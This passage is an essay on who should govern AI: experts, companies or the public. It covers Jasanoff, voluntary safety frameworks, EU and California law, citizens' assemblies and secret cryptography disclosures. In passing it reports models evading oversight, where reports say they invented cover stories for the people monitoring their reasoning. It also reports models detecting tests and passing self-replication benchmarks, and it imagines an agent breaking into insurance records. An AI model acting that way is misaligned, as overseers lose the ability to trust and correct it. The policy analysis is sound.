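Their criticism does fit another part of the letter. The institute left "AI labs and independent experts" to write the safety rules for the pause together, with other outside experts auditing them. Governments could stop the work, but specialists would decide what counted as safe enough to resume it. The letter ended with the hope that a pause would "give society a chance to adapt". Blue and Hogan object that this treats society as passive. The phrase is also close to Jasanoff's definition of technological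 determinism.

The institute has since moved closer to the critics. In 2025 it published a statement, now signed by more than 134,000 people, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in would let the public refuse a technology that experts considered safe, which is the right that Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut wanted for gene editing. In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

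The charge of industry control therefore looks weak against the institute today, but the complaint about agenda-setting remains, because an organisation can oppose the companies and still choose the questions for everyone else. In January 2026 the institute held another meeting, in New Orleans, and according to the page for *Keep The Future Human* (2026), it wrote the preamble.

### Are extreme risks a distraction?

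Blue and Hogan dismiss talk of extinction as "doomsday speculations". Stilgoe, writing in 2023, called science-fiction scenarios a "displacement activity" that let people avoid confronting present dangers. At the time, he could reasonably say that harms from biased or unreliable systems were well documented and catastrophic harms were not.

Newer evidence shows that dangerous AI abilities are no longer science fiction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that they can complete cybersecurity tasks that require more than ten years' professional experience. The models also had success rates above 60 per cent on benchmark tasks that test self-replication, the ability to make working copies of themselves, although they were still unlikely to manage it outside the tests. These findings don't make extinction likely, but a government that waited for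 dangerous abilities to become real before acting would already be late.

There is also little sign that people must choose between the two sets of worries. Spitfire News reported on a Humans First meeting in New York where nearly everyone raised a hand when asked about mass surveillance. The organisers also warned that AI might kill everyone. One of them said the group had started with help from the Center for AI Safety, which published a well-known statement on extinction risk in 2023. The Harvard Independent reported that De Blasio, Jasanoff's partner in the Harvard conference, has compared AI's danger to that of nuclear weapons while calling for a "democratic methodology" to deal with it. Neither Blue and Hogan nor Stilgoe offers measurements showing that concern about catastrophe has reduced attention to other harms.

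Stilgoe's better argument does not depend on whether the risks are real. He accepts that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton rang important alarm bells, but adds that "alarm bells do not tell us what to do next". A researcher who correctly predicts that a model could attack a power grid has no special authority to decide whether the company should sell, restrict or stop building it.

A single incident could also involve both kinds of risk. Suppose a company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a public health insurer's records, and the company told the government only months later. That would be a privacy problem of the sort Blue and Hogan want governments to attend to, and also a small case of an AI system acting outside its proper limits. An elected government that didn't know about the breach could not respond until the company chose to report it.

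### Promises that companies make and judge themselves

Companies' main public promises about the safety of such systems have been voluntary commitments, which no law requires them to make or keep. In July 2023, leading AI companies made several promises to the White House, including that they would test models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, in which each company says which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

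Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared these voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices that use AI. He asked the same six questions about each and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. He took his criteria from political theory rather than from Jasanoff. The voluntary commitments came last, failing on four of the six questions.

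| Rost's criterion | US medical-device regulation | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Power to correct | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Protection from arbitrary power | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Decisions at the right level | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
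| Resilience | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The failing mark for accountability is the best supported. For Rost, accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and penalise it. Companies choose what to disclose, and the commitments create no such body. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, some outside observers thought it had weakened several promises, but nobody outside the company could demand an explanation. No outside mechanism came into play in 2024 either, when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people.

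Rost's mark for legitimacy is more debatable. His stated test is whether those in charge publicly justify their decisions in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept. But he fails the companies largely because no legislature or public authorised their commitments, which is a different test. A company that publishes its framework has given some public justification, even if many people would reject it, so a mark of "strained" would be defensible.

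Rost made all the ratings himself and asks other researchers to check them. He says he cannot tell whether the commitments score badly because the models are so capable or because the companies designed weak rules. He rates how the arrangement is built rather than how many promises each company kept. A company could keep every promise and still fail on accountability, because it would still be judging its own conduct. He credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required, and several have delayed or restricted models after their own tests.

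Experts at the Food and Drug Administration run medical-device regulation. They review the evidence, but their advisory committees meet in public, Congress oversees them, and they can recall a product. Rost gives them the highest mark for accountability. His results are therefore evidence against letting companies supervise themselves, but not against experts in general.

### Jasanoff's seven questions

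Jasanoff also wants experts to keep a role. In an August 2026 interview, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* (Farrar, 2026), she said that people may be content to let physicists settle among themselves whether they have found a new particle. On matters that affect society more widely, such as infectious disease, people may want more lay involvement and openness. She offered seven questions to help find the right balance between leaving a matter to experts and holding a referendum on it.

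The table lists those questions, slightly shortened, with answers for the 2017 principles and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The answers for Anthropic's policy are based on Rost's account, which covers the policy up to its May 2025 revision.

| Question | Asilomar AI Principles | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who posed the questions? | The Future of Life Institute, which drafted the first list | Anthropic, which chose the risks to cover |
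| Who claims to be an expert? | About 150 invited researchers, executives and scholars | The company, which interprets its own results |
| On what authority? | Professional standing | Control of the model |
| Using what evidence? | Existing reports and surveys of participants | Mainly the company's own tests |
| Under what oversight? | None, since the principles are voluntary | Outside testing only if the company agrees to it |
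| What openings are there for opposing views? | Surveys and small groups, for participants only | No consultation with outsiders before the 2025 revision |
| Who settles disagreements? | The participants, by a 90 per cent vote | The company |

Anthropic's policy does worse than the principles on the last two questions, although it is far more specific about what the company will do. Its evidence also has a weakness, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models detected, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, that they were being tested. Outside testers would face the same difficulty. New laws in California and the European Union have begun to change the answer to the question about oversight.

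Some of the answers matter more than others, but Jasanoff does not rank them in her list. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is largely a technical question, and few people would want a public vote on how to test for it. Anyone writing a safety framework also has to decide how large a chance of disaster is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. Anthropic's engineers know no more about what is acceptable than the people who would bear the risk, but under the policy as Rost describes it, the company answers both questions.

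## The case for expert-led AI governance, and where the two sides part

The usual defence of expert-led AI governance is that outsiders cannot yet do it. Hadfield and Clark (2026) explain why in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark at Anthropic, so the article is partly an insider's account. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but in machine learning they write a procedure for learning, and the computer derives its own rules from huge amounts of data. The designers cannot fully predict how the system will behave, and they cannot test every use, because customers think of uses that nobody planned for. A legislature can order companies to make such a system safe, but somebody still has to invent a test for safety.

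Law is also slow. Hadfield and Clark posted a first version of their proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. By the time a law journal published it in 2026, companies had released several generations of far stronger models. Wong, who wants more public control, grants in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that self-regulation can be quicker and more inventive than legislation. She adds that doctors and lawyers in many countries regulate themselves well.

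Companies also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Defenders of expert-led governance have in mind cases like this, where people who understand a model find a danger before customers can use it.

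Hadfield and Clark call many choices in AI policy "deeply value-laden", such as how much political or economic instability to accept in return for efficiency, and they want democratically accountable bodies to make them. They thus concede much of Jasanoff's case against technocracy. Instead of letting companies govern themselves, they propose a new industry of private regulators. A government would set the result it wanted, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and would license and audit the regulators. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to devise better tests.

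This divides the work sensibly, but the companies would pay the regulators that inspect them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Government auditors could probably catch a lax regulator of self-driving cars, because car accidents are common enough to count. They would find it much harder to catch a regulator that was lax about catastrophic risks, because its record would look perfect until a catastrophe happened.

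### Do voluntary rules delay law or prepare it?

Defenders also say that companies' voluntary rules give legislators a draft to work from, and this is roughly what happened in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) lists that threshold as in force. Developers above it can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Each company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework. Anthropic had published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. In less than two years, a voluntary practice of three companies became a standard way to satisfy a statute. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining developers.

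The code sets four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But each company still proposes its own criteria for how much of a danger is acceptable. Ansari cites a legal critique with a similar complaint about the Act itself, which it says "delegates critical risk-definition tasks to private actors". European law has therefore kept the feature of self-regulation that Jasanoff would object to most.

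California took a simpler approach. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law addresses part of Rost's complaint about accountability, because it legally binds companies to what they publish. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

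SB 53 holds a company to its current safety framework, but the company can replace that framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law would not prevent a change like the one Anthropic made early in 2026, when it rewrote its safety pledge so that it could keep racing its rivals rather than delay risky AI, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

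In the same report, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argues that companies have stalled meaningful regulation for years. He says the race they now use as an excuse might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their commitments into law. California's earlier attempt at regulation supports his argument. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and made it easier to sue developers over catastrophes. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, the milder law that followed, is much closer to what the companies were already doing. Wong warns more generally that legislators who lack technical skills tend to copy industry's rules, which preserves the priorities the industry had when it wrote them.

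Historical cases give the defenders a little support. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers efforts by private actors to coordinate on a danger with little government involvement. Such efforts are rare, and only six cases resembled AI development even loosely, among them the 1975 Asilomar conference and the 1939 attempt by Leo Szilard and other physicists to keep nuclear research from Germany. Self-governance was more likely when the risks were obvious, the field was small, and journals or respected scientists supported it. It was also more likely when the government seemed ready to step in if nobody else acted. Governments usually did step in afterwards.

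Six cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that self-regulation depends partly on the government's readiness to act. If companies restrain themselves partly because they face the threat of legislation, then lobbying that removes that threat also weakens their restraint.

AI meets some of the other conditions, since a handful of companies lead the field and famous scientists are alarmed. But nobody has the role that journals had in biology, and one of the largest customers pushed for fewer limits. When Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts. Critics who want governments to take over from companies need to account for this case,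 because the government wanted fewer limits than the company did.

### Experts or interested parties?

Jasanoff's complaint about technocracy combines an objection to relying on expert judgement with an objection to experts' conflicts of interest. Many AI safety researchers would separate the two. They do not object to expert judgement, but they do not trust experts whose employer needs to release the next model.

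Madison Mills (2026) of Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had invented cover stories to satisfy the people monitoring their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

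OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed work on one model to improve security. Since the sources are anonymous and disagree with one another, Mills has not shown that the models are unsafe. But the article makes it hard to keep treating a company's decision as its experts' judgement. The public can learn from a safety framework what the company decided, but not how many of its specialists thought the decision was wrong.

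Some of those specialists have left. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In October Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, urged other researchers to leave too, in an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that shareholders, profit and the race with rivals constrain even those chief executives who speak openly about the danger. A week earlier Jasper Jackson had made a similar point in a headline in Transformer, which published the letter. Jackson wrote that scrapping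 a model called Astra 6.1 looked like a good call, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that AI companies' warnings are a sales pitch meant to make their products seem impressive. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the same danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. The survey doesn't measure how likely the disaster is, but it shows that people with nothing to sell also worry about it.

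Bengio's advice has a drawback, which he partly admits when he says that people inside the companies have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". If the most worried people leave, the less worried will write the next safety framework, and outsiders will know less about what the companies are developing. His alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Public money of this kind could pay for experts who don't answer to shareholders, but they would still need a law to give them access to other companies' models.

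Independence would not satisfy Jasanoff either. In his letter Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is a moral judgement. Many people would agree with it, but someone with a fatal illness might accept a small risk to everyone in exchange for faster medical research. Bengio himself doesn't seem to want scientists to make the final decisions. In September he told the news agency AFP that institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards should govern AI, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports.

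### Can public deliberation keep up?

Asking for democratic safeguards is easier than designing ones that can keep pace with AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement called "We Must Act Now", which appealed to economists, policymakers and technology leaders. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that the appeal left out ordinary people. She designs citizens' assemblies and advocates for them, but she acknowledges that the trials so far have changed little.

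In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants proposed statements online and voted on one another's. Anthropic then trained a test model on the results, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. This is decent evidence that people without technical training can write rules that engineers can use. But the experiment did not change who writes Claude's rules. A small internal team wrote the new "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and from the model itself.

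Meta's trials came closer to public deliberation, because people talked to one another. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying on the company's virtual reality platform. Two more forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants considered how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep data. The trials showed that large numbers of ordinary people can discuss such subjects. But Meta chose the subjects, and the forums were based on the assumption that the company would build the product. Landemore does not name any policy that Meta changed as a result.

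The quickest exercise took place in 2025, when an AI interviewer built by Anthropic asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. It was also the most limited, because only Anthropic's customers could take part and they never heard one another's views.

Landemore proposes to build on such exercises in three stages. AI companies would first consult people worldwide through their chatbots and, within months, draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. Participants in live online discussions would then test and correct the draft. Citizens' assemblies in each country would follow, then a global assembly that could amend or replace everything before it. She admits that the first stage has serious faults. The models that summarise people's answers have leanings of their own, which in a comparison by The Economist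 were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. The companies would also be running a consultation about themselves, so she wants the United Nations to convene the last stage.

Her first stage looks too easy for companies to steer, but she is right that the public can help govern AI even though it develops quickly. Models change every few months, but the question of how much risk to accept for what benefits changes much more slowly, so an assembly could take a year to answer it without the answer being out of date. Testers should judge whether a particular model has crossed a line, since that has to be settled in days. Nobody has yet tried having a public body set the limit for a dangerous ability and experts apply it, so nobody knows how well it would work.

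Opinion polls are quicker than any of this, but they show less. Pollsters write the questions, and respondents who say AI is developing too fast do not have to choose a remedy or say what they would give up for it. One may want a ban on superintelligence, another a slower rollout of chatbots in schools. An assembly is meant to show what people think after a weekend of hearing from engineers, nurses and one another, which a poll cannot do.

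### When openness is dangerous

Public deliberation requires information, and some information about AI helps attackers. The hardest case so far arose in December 2026 and involved cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

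Secret discussions had been going on for months, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares them to "a secret regulatory regime". Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models.

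So a few companies and the executive branch decided what the public would learn. In their statement, the companies mention no consultation with independent cryptographers, the banks and hospitals that depend on the affected systems, or anyone representing the people whose data is at stake. A government was involved and seems to have had real power over the companies, so this was no longer self-regulation. But it also wasn't the kind of public authority Jasanoff has in mind.

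The secrecy also caused confusion. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA, in a separate notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but few readers could have judged whether they were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes a week of increasingly dire speculation that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

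The day before the companies' announcement, Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a weakness in systems people are using, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because cryptographers trust a system when many people have tried and failed to break it. She adds that mathematical ideas spread across countries and laboratories, so adversaries would probably find the same weaknesses anyway.

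Anthropic and OpenAI cite her on that last point but leave out her hope that AI companies and security agencies would also coordinate with "the cryptographic research community". Their account of who was consulted does not mention that community. This matters because secret findings do not get the outside scrutiny that she credits with making cryptography strong. On 30 November, by contrast, Anthropic published a different set of AI-assisted findings about some of the newer encryption methods. Within days, Goldwasser could tell the public that the attack would need astronomical computing resources and left some related systems untouched. No independent expert can offer the same reassurance about the weaknesses that the companies kept secret.

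There is still a strong case for keeping the methods secret. Szilard and his colleagues had good reason to keep nuclear results from Germany. But their caution contributed to a government project so secret that the public had no say over the atomic bomb before the United States used it. For cryptography, this may mean that officials should keep the mathematics secret but publish the procedure. They could reveal who took part in the decision and whether the companies complied with the request to pause, without helping an attacker. They could also set a date for disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Replacing the internet's cryptography will take far longer than that, but a legislature could set a later deadline and appoint someone outside the companies and the NSA to enforce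 it.
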